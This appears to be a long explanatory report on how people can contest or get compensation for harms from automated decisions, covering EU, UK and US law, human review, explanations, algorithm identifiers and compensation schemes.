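To contest a score, the applicant needs to know what it was based on. The GDPR entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment suggested she could not afford it.

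The Court held that the company must explain, in a form she can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Telling her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different may be enough, but sending her a complicated formula is not.

Suppose a lender requires a credit score of 600 and an applicant has 580. The credit bureau tells her that two late payments lowered her score by 45 points and that moving last year lowered it by another 15. Without the late payments, she would have had 625. If somebody else made those late payments, she can contest the score. If they were hers, the explanation only helps with recourse, by showing her that paying on time should raise her score.

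Companies worry that such explanations reveal trade secrets or help people game the score. The Court did not dismiss this concern, but it ruled out a blanket refusal. A company that claims secrecy has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. Someone outside the company therefore checks the details, even if the applicant never sees them. In November 2025, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations, according to PPC Land.

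### Has the EU changed Article 22?

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would turn the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions into a list of conditions under which companies may make them. It would also make clear that a company may automate a decision even where a human could have made it. That would widen the exception for decisions necessary for a contract, because a driver could no longer argue that automation was unnecessary when an employee could have done the job.

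EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would replace a ban with limited exceptions. National governments also seem to have been unconvinced. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text between governments appeared to drop the change. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Neither Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) nor Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) lists Article 22 among the GDPR changes in that position.

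The Commission's version could still return. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations start once the European Parliament has its own position.

### A right to an explanation that leaves out the grid

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain what role the AI played and the main elements of the decision. This right applies even if a human made the final decision, so it covers cases that Article 22 of the GDPR does not.

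Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. They include AI that assesses creditworthiness and AI that companies use to manage workers or end their contracts, so the loan applicant and probably the driver could use Article 86. But Article 86 excludes one entry on the list, which covers AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

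The exclusion probably makes less difference to the family than it seems to. Safety components rarely make decisions about a named person, so most blackouts would fall outside Article 86 anyway. Many of the devices, such as relays, also aren't AI as the Act defines it. The exclusion would matter if a network company used AI to choose which homes to disconnect. The family could then be worse off than the loan applicant, even though the software had singled them out.

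The EU has postponed the main duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it may still formally apply from August 2026. However, it depends on the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so people probably cannot rely on it until those rules apply.

### When the product is defective

Under the new Product Liability Directive, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and caused the damage. They don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and it doesn't matter whether anyone made a decision. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly includes software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud.

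Suppose a faulty software update makes a new home battery overheat, and the fire causes €8,000 of damage to a family's kitchen. The manufacturer holds the evidence, as Fujitsu did with Horizon. If the family presents enough facts to make its claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose it, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the battery was defective.

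The family may still be unable to understand the evidence. If the technology is so complex that proving the case is excessively difficult, the family only has to show that a defect, or its link to the fire, is likely. The court then presumes the defect or the link unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

Suppose the same update makes the battery charge when power is expensive, which adds €300 to the family's bills. They could not claim this under the directive, which covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost private data, but not purely financial loss. For the same reason, it does not cover the driver's lost income or the applicant's refused loan. It also excludes property used only for business, so the restaurant owner in Seville could not claim for her food.

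Electricity counts as a product, as it did under the old directive. In 2022, in a case against the French network company Enedis, the Court of Justice ruled that a company that changes the voltage of electricity for delivery to customers is a producer. A family whose fridge burns out in a power surge can therefore argue that the electricity was defective. That argument is harder to make for food that spoils in a blackout, because no electricity was delivered. The family could bring a claim against the manufacturer of a relay that disconnected a plant too early, but that claim is weaker if the plant's owner chose the wrong setting, because the relay then worked as configured.

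The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had led to the AI's output. It could have helped people claim for financial losses where national law compensates them. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement. People with such claims still depend on national rules about fault and proof.

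### Britain and the United States

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but loosened its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A company can now make most significant decisions by machine alone if it has a legitimate interest in doing so, without needing one of the EU's three exceptions. It must tell people about the decisions and give them a way to contest them and get a human review, as Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains. The law firm adds that Uber's old process would not necessarily have been legal in the UK.

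In practice, EU and UK law differ mostly in when a person reviews the driver's case. In the EU, unless an exception applies, a person must review it before the company blocks him, while in the UK the software can block him first and a person can review the case afterwards. The British approach stops fraud faster, but an innocent driver loses income while he waits for the review.

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 22, but it has long had strong rules on credit refusals. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must generally notify an applicant within 30 days and either give the specific main reasons or tell her she can ask for them. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles her to the score, the main factors that lowered it and a free copy of the report. She can dispute mistakes, and the credit bureau must usually investigate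 within 30 days.

These rights apply whether a person or a program refused her, so, unlike an applicant who relies on Article 22, she doesn't have to find out how the lender reached its decision. But she has no general right to make the lender reconsider, even after the bureau corrects its mistake.

American drivers' rights depend more on where they live. California's Proposition 22 requires companies like Uber to offer deactivated drivers an appeal. In April 2026, Rideshare Drivers United, which represents about 20,000 app-based workers, sued Uber, alleging that it ignored this requirement (Wallace (2026), in *USA*). Drivers may therefore have to sue to use their right to appeal.

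State laws on AI are less settled. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law that would let people correct wrong data and appeal against AI-based refusals of credit, housing or work. Legislators then postponed its start from February to June 2026 while companies pressed for a narrower version. California's privacy regulator has made rules that require companies, from January 2027, to notify people about automated decisions and, in many cases, let them opt out or appeal to a human. But California's privacy law exempts much of the data that lenders use, because federal financial laws already cover it.

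### The family without a decision

The family whose power went off has none of these rights to a review or an explanation in any of the three places, because nobody refused them anything and no file about them contains a mistake. The same is true of the air passengers stranded by one flight plan and the Australian neighbour without a battery. The law mostly offers them claims for negligence or breach of contract, where they would face all the same problems of proof as the restaurant owner.

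Proving that a company was at fault may not be enough to win compensation. During the New York blackout of 1977, Julius Strauss, a 77-year-old tenant, fell on a dark staircase in his apartment building. A jury in another case had found the electricity company, Consolidated Edison, grossly negligent in causing the blackout. But New York's highest court ruled in 1985 that the company owed Strauss no duty for the staircase, because his landlord was the customer for the lighting there. The judges feared that the company would otherwise face claims from almost everyone in the city.

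That concern is reasonable, as it was for NERL's liability to air passengers, but it means that the more people one failure harms, the more reluctant a court may be to let each of them sue.

More precise control could bring some of these families under Article 22. Load shedding usually disconnects whole neighbourhoods, without using data about anyone who lives there. A network company could instead use smart meters to spare homes with medical equipment. If its program wrongly disconnected one of those homes, it would have made a decision about the family based on their own data, with an obviously significant effect. The family could ask for an explanation and, unless a law authorising the scheme set other safeguards, for a person to review the decision. If the company had disconnected the whole neighbourhood, they would have had no such decision to contest, even if the power was off for just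 as long.

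## What makes redress work in practice?

If a smart-meter program wrongly disconnects a family, they may have a legal right to ask for a person to review the decision. Whether the review gets their power back depends on what the reviewer can see, how much time she has and whether she is allowed to overrule the program.

### Reviewers who can say no

Experiments suggest that we shouldn't assume a reviewer will catch a program's mistakes. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an experiment in which students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with help from a computer that was very reliable but not perfect. These students missed events that the computer failed to mention, and sometimes followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. Students without the computer monitored the instruments better.

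Overruling a program can also make decisions worse. For *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked people online to predict whether defendants would miss their trial or be arrested again. People who saw a program's risk estimates still made worse predictions than the program alone, and couldn't tell how accurate the program was. They also tended to adjust the estimates upwards for black defendants and downwards for white ones.

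Trained staff can catch an automated system's errors when they have their own sources of information. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a program scores reports of possible child abuse or neglect, and staff decide which ones to investigate. A technical fault made it show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the program when its score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. Staff also had details from the call and could look up the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit.

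Polish job centres had a less successful arrangement. From 2014, a program sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could move people to another group but did so in fewer than one in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation. AlgorithmWatch attributed this to a lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

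A low rate of changes could mean that reviewers approve everything or that the program is accurate. A better test is to give reviewers some decisions that the company knows are wrong and count how many they catch. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff check.

Proper review takes a lot of time. In the earlier fraud example, a bank's program flags 1,089 of every 100,000 payments, and 999 of those are honest. If a reviewer spends three minutes on each flagged payment, the work takes about 54 hours. If she spends 20 minutes, enough to read the account history and call the customer, it takes 363 hours. A bank that budgets for 54 hours can truthfully say that a person reviews every case, but the reviewer will have little time to find out which payments were flagged by mistake.

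Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that people who are constantly asked for approval get tired and approve things without much thought. They recommend focusing human attention on actions that are uncertain, hard to reverse or likely to affect other people.

The reviewer's position in the company matters too. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues for an impartial second look with published timelines, access for reviewers, and remedies that correct both the outcome and the rule behind it. He addresses what would lead people to accept AI's authority and doesn't test which reviews catch the most errors. But correcting the rule is important for automated decisions. If a reviewer reinstates one driver but leaves a faulty detour detector running, the detector will suspend the next driver for the same reason.

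### What an explanation can prove

A person who asks for a review usually has to say what was wrong with the decision. Two papers from 2026 argue that counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have led to a different result, are rarely enough. Many researchers had hoped that explanations would help, especially counterfactual ones.

Suppose a bank rejects a woman who earns €2,990 a month and tells her that it would have accepted her at €3,000. She replies that two people with almost the same income should get the same decision. Even if she is right, this shows only that one of the two decisions is wrong, and it could be the hypothetical acceptance. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that this kind of argument can reveal an error near her case but can't establish that her own rejection was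 wrong.

They reach similar conclusions about two other common methods. LIME estimates whether each fact pushed the program's result up or down in similar cases. It might show that asking for a larger loan improved the woman's chances, which seems odd. Anchors looks for a set of facts that almost always produces the same decision in similar cases, such as a short work history that leads to rejection whatever the applicant's salary. Either method can expose a strange pattern, but most models make some errors, so a strange pattern in similar cases is weak evidence about the decision in one person's case.

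Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, point out that every decision has many true counterfactuals, or changes that would have led to a different outcome. They describe a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whom a bank rejects because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. If the bank tells her what ratio would have got her approved, she can calculate that hers is already lower and discover the mistake. If it mentions another change that would have worked, such as a larger deposit, she learns nothing about the error. The bank may prefer to give her the explanation that is least useful for a complaint.

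Discrimination can be especially hard to rule out this way. A program might reject a black woman and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. To find this out, somebody would have to test both changes together. With ten characteristics that the program should ignore, and only one alternative for each, there are 2<sup>10</sup> − 1 = 1,023 combinations to test.

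The two papers set different standards. Huang and Grote ask what should be enough to trigger a review, and think a counterfactual such as "you would have been accepted if you were white" can be enough. Freiesleben and colleagues leave discrimination aside and ask what should overturn a decision by the decision-maker's own standards. A counterfactual can therefore justify a review without being enough to overturn the decision.

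Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could be enough:

- **Wrong data:** Aisha shows that the bank recorded her debts incorrectly and that the program accepts her with the right figures. For this, she needs to see her data and be able to run the program again with different values.
- **Missing evidence:** A student whom a program accuses of cheating produces dated drafts of her essay, which the program never considered. The researchers prove that using more information can't increase the expected number of wrong decisions, provided that the program makes the best possible use of it.
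- **Disagreement between equally good models:** The bank trains many models in the same way, with equally defensible settings, and they disagree about the applicant.

Suppose 70 of 100 such models reject her and 30 accept her. If rejection is correct, 30 models are wrong, and if acceptance is correct, 70 are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. Her own rejection doesn't necessarily have a 30% chance of being wrong, because the bank's model may be one of the 70 that got it right. But the disagreement among the models shows that her result depended partly on arbitrary choices, which is a good reason for a person to look at her case.

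This evidence is expensive to provide because the bank would have to train extra models, give applicants some access to its program and read what they send in. Huang and Grote propose limiting the number of queries per person, because unlimited queries could reveal private data or let somebody copy the model. They also want case workers to help people choose their questions. In one of their examples, a program predicts that a vegan man is at high risk of chronic fatigue, presumably because vegans often get too little iron. He has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron, but he would need some medical knowledge to see why this undermines the prediction.

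Both papers rely on theory and examples and do not measure whether applicants win more challenges with this help. Wrong data seems the most practical of the three kinds of evidence to start with. A bank can show an applicant what it has recorded about her without explaining its model, and she is often best placed to notice a mistake.

### Knowing which program acted

When the harm comes from a market or a chain of machines, people first have to find out which program acted. From 29 October 2027, reports of standard electricity and gas trades in the EU must include an Algorithm ID, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/256* (2026) defines as the code identifying the algorithm that placed the order or concluded the trade. The same form records the trader's login or account, the time of each event and links to related orders. Companies must report exchange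 trades, including changes to orders, within two working days, according to ACER's *Open Letter on the Implications of Regulation (EU) 2026/256 on Data Reporting* (2026).

Suppose a trading company runs one program to sell its wind power and another to profit from price differences. If its orders disrupt the market, investigators could use the programs' IDs to tell which one placed each order. They would still have to find out why the program placed the disruptive orders. National regulators can ask a company to describe its trading strategies, parameters and risk controls, and ACER notes that companies must keep these records for five years.

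An algorithm's ID is less useful if it stays the same when the algorithm changes, because an investigator who wants to reproduce an order needs the version that was running when the order was placed. Eurex, a derivatives exchange, is adapting its registration file so that members can mark an algorithm as new or substantially updated.

The reports may also fail to show when companies share software. If ten battery owners use the same vendor's bidding program and each assigns it a different code, the program will look like ten different algorithms. This would hide the connection Eschenbaum needed for his study of Australian batteries. ACER could prevent this by requiring a common code for each vendor's software. Even then, the reports would go to regulators, so a household that paid too much for electricity still couldn't look up which program had raised the price.

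Chan and colleagues proposed similar identifiers for AI agents in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Each running copy of an AI system could have an ID linked to information about it, such as its history of incidents. A shop or bank dealing with an agent could then check what it is and report a problem. An ID for the agent alone may not be enough, because one agent can take thousands of actions. Shi and DiFranzo want each action to have its own identifier, linked to the permission behind it, the records and a way to get the action corrected.

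They looked for these connections in 63 public documents about agent systems, of which 46 were research papers. The other 17 included technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

| What the document clearly described | Documents out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Tools through which the agent acts | 40 |
| Monitoring or records of its actions | 37 |
| A check before a consequential action | 6 |
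| An independent check of the result | 4 |
| A way to undo or repair outside effects | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 |

Shi and DiFranzo found only one document that clearly described a way to challenge an action, and it was about designing contestable AI in general, not about a working agent system. Of the others, 38 mentioned repair in part and 28 mentioned challenges in part, often without specifying who would review a complaint or which effects the operator could undo. Shi and DiFranzo did not count an agent's repeated attempts at a task as repair. If an agent has cancelled the wrong passenger's flight, for example, trying again doesn't restore the booking.

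These figures describe documents, so they don't show how many companies have such procedures. Shi and DiFranzo selected documents that gave unusual detail about how agents run, and one person did most of the classification. Many of the research papers also had no particular reason to discuss complaints. Still, if a company has a complaints procedure but doesn't publish it, a passenger who never used the agent will have trouble finding it.

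Full logs of an agent's work can also expose customers' messages or let employers watch their staff more closely. The passenger needs to know only what the agent did to her booking, on whose authority, which company is responsible and how to get any mistake corrected.

### Payment without a complaint

Automatic compensation, like the Portuguese payments for ordinary power cuts, is paid without anyone having to explain or prove what went wrong. In Great Britain, the energy regulator, Ofgem, requires suppliers to pay a household £40 (£30 until January 2025) if they miss an appointment or take too long to complete a switch to a new supplier. The supplier has ten working days to pay and owes another £40 if it is late.

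Most British train passengers have to claim. Under a scheme called Delay Repay, most train companies pay the following:

| Delay | Compensation |
|---|---|
| 15 to 29 minutes | 25% of the single fare |
| 30 to 59 minutes | 50% of the single fare |
| 60 to 119 minutes | The full single fare |
| Two hours or more | The full fare, including the return |

Only 35% of passengers entitled to compensation claimed it in 2016, up from 12% in 2013, according to the passenger watchdog Transport Focus. Claiming has become easier since then, so the share may now be higher. If 1,000 passengers with £40 single tickets arrive 35 minutes late, the company owes them £20,000. If 35% of them claim, it pays £7,000 and keeps £13,000, which gives it some reason to leave the claim form complicated.

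Some train companies have paid compensation automatically, but only where they knew who had travelled. In 2016, c2c, which runs trains between London and Essex, began doing this for registered smartcard users. A company can't do it for somebody who bought a paper ticket with cash. Electricity networks should find it easier, because they know where each customer lives and a smart meter can report when the power goes off and comes back.

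A fixed payment rarely matches the loss. A £40 payment may be generous for someone who waited at home for an engineer who never came, but it is far too little for someone who lost a day's wages. Paying it can also be cheaper for the company than fixing the problem. If preventing each missed appointment costs £60, a supplier that cares only about its costs will miss the appointment and pay the £40.

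Exemptions for exceptional events often remove compensation when the most people need it, as happened to 6.4 million Portuguese customers after the Iberian blackout. If each had received €20, the total would have been €128 million, about 60 times what Portuguese customers received for all interruptions in 2025.

Compensation schemes can limit their cost in less drastic ways. In Britain, a network company normally has to restore power within 12 hours to avoid paying compensation, but in severe weather it has 24 or 48 hours, depending on the storm. Customers without power for several days can therefore still get compensation. In the EU, by contrast, train companies have not had to pay compensation since June 2023 when extreme weather or another extraordinary event outside their control causes a delay, though strikes by railway staff are not exempt. Britain's Delay Repay has no such exemption,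 which shows that a scheme can cover exceptional events when its payments are limited to the ticket price.

### Ombudsmen and AI-written complaints

Someone whose loss doesn't fit a fixed payment needs a person to judge the case. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service can order a bank to pay compensation, and its final decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it. The service received over 305,000 complaints in the year to March 2025, up from about 199,000 the year before, and decided roughly a third of cases in the customer's favour. People who go to an ombudsman have usually complained to the company first without success, so that share is a poor guide to how often banks make mistakes.

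The ombudsman service is slow. Customers normally have to complain first to the company, which generally has eight weeks to answer, or 15 working days for many complaints about payments. The ombudsman's investigation can then take months. This process works reasonably well for refunds but much less well for frozen accounts.

AI makes complaints easier to write but can make them slower to resolve. Which?, a British consumer group, reports that Marc Harris, the ombudsman's chief operating officer, wrote in a March blog post that up to a third of a sample of recent complaints appeared to be AI-generated or heavily AI-assisted. Some cited laws and rulings that don't exist, and caseworkers had to check them, which delayed other customers' cases too. Some people replied to a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages. At two minutes a page, a caseworker would need almost seven hours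 to read such a reply.

The one-third figure is a rough estimate, because it is hard to tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote a text. The ombudsman also said the problem was not yet major for the industry. Some of the worst submissions came from claims companies and solicitors who charged customers for their help, so banning customers from using chatbots would not fix the whole problem.

It would also take away a benefit. Harris said AI could help people explain their complaints more clearly and make support easier to access, especially for some vulnerable and neurodivergent customers. A customer who struggles to write a formal letter may have a good case. A short form with fields for what happened, when, and how much it cost would help her and leave less room for invented case law.

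### When thousands of people lose a little

An ombudsman mostly decides complaints one at a time, which is inefficient when a program has made the same mistake thousands of times. Collective claims let the people affected share the cost of proving the mistake, but getting the compensation to them can be difficult.

In 2019, Justin Gutmann, a consumer campaigner, brought a claim for London rail passengers who had allegedly paid twice for part of their journey. They had travelcards that covered London, but said that train companies had not made it easy enough to buy a ticket from the edge of the travelcard's area. One company, Stagecoach South Western Trains, agreed in 2024 to pay up to £25 million. Passengers had to apply for their share and received only about £216,000, less than 1% of the maximum.

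A much larger case against Mastercard began in 2016, on behalf of more than 40 million people who had allegedly paid higher prices because of its card fees. The claim was for about £14 billion, or roughly £300 each. In 2025 the tribunal approved a £200 million settlement. Even if all of it had been divided equally among the people affected, each would have received less than £5.

A settlement may be low because the claim was inflated or weak. The Stagecoach result is more worrying, because the money was available and almost nobody collected it. Refunds work better when the organisation that owes them already has a record of each payment, as the Australian government did when it refunded Robodebt payments. A court or regulator could then order a company to correct every affected account, without waiting for customers to apply.

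### Fast decisions and slower repairs

Most redress happens after an automated system has acted, so it need not slow the system down. A relay can disconnect a burning transformer immediately, and any appeal can follow. Companies often object that appeals would slow down systems whose main value is speed, which is true if a person has to approve each action beforehand.

The right remedy depends on how the harm develops. If a program freezes an account, suspends a driver or disconnects a home, the harm grows every day, but an employee can end it by reversing the decision. These cases need someone on duty who can restore service immediately and investigate afterwards. A price spike or a short blackout is over before anyone can appeal, so the useful remedy is compensation or a correction, such as the cancellation of trades after the 2010 flash crash.

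Some actions can't be undone and are hard to compensate for, such as draining the backup battery of someone on a ventilator. These need to be checked in advance, but that doesn't have to delay the program. A person can update a list of customers with medical needs every week, and the program can consult it in milliseconds. Shi and DiFranzo make a similar distinction for AI agents. An automatic check may be enough when an agent adds an item to a shopping basket, because a wrong item is easy to remove. Before buying a nonrefundable ticket, the agent should show the user the exact itinerary and final price.

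A company must also decide whether to suspend drivers while it reviews their cases, and the better choice depends partly on how many of them are honest. Suppose a program flags 100 drivers for fraud. Each honest driver loses €100 a day while suspended, and each dishonest one costs the company and its passengers €60 a day while working. If 60 of the 100 are honest, suspending everyone costs the honest drivers €6,000 a day, while letting everyone work allows €2,400 of fraud a day, so it is better to let them work during the review. If only 20 are honest, suspension costs the honest drivers €2,000 a day and prevents €4,800 of fraud, so it is better to suspend everyone until the review is finished.

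The company may not know how many of the flagged drivers are honest, and it has little reason to find out while drivers bear the cost of its mistakes. If it had to pay every driver it cleared for the days of work they lost, slow reviews would cost it money too. It could still suspend people within seconds, but it would have a reason to reinstate honest drivers quickly.
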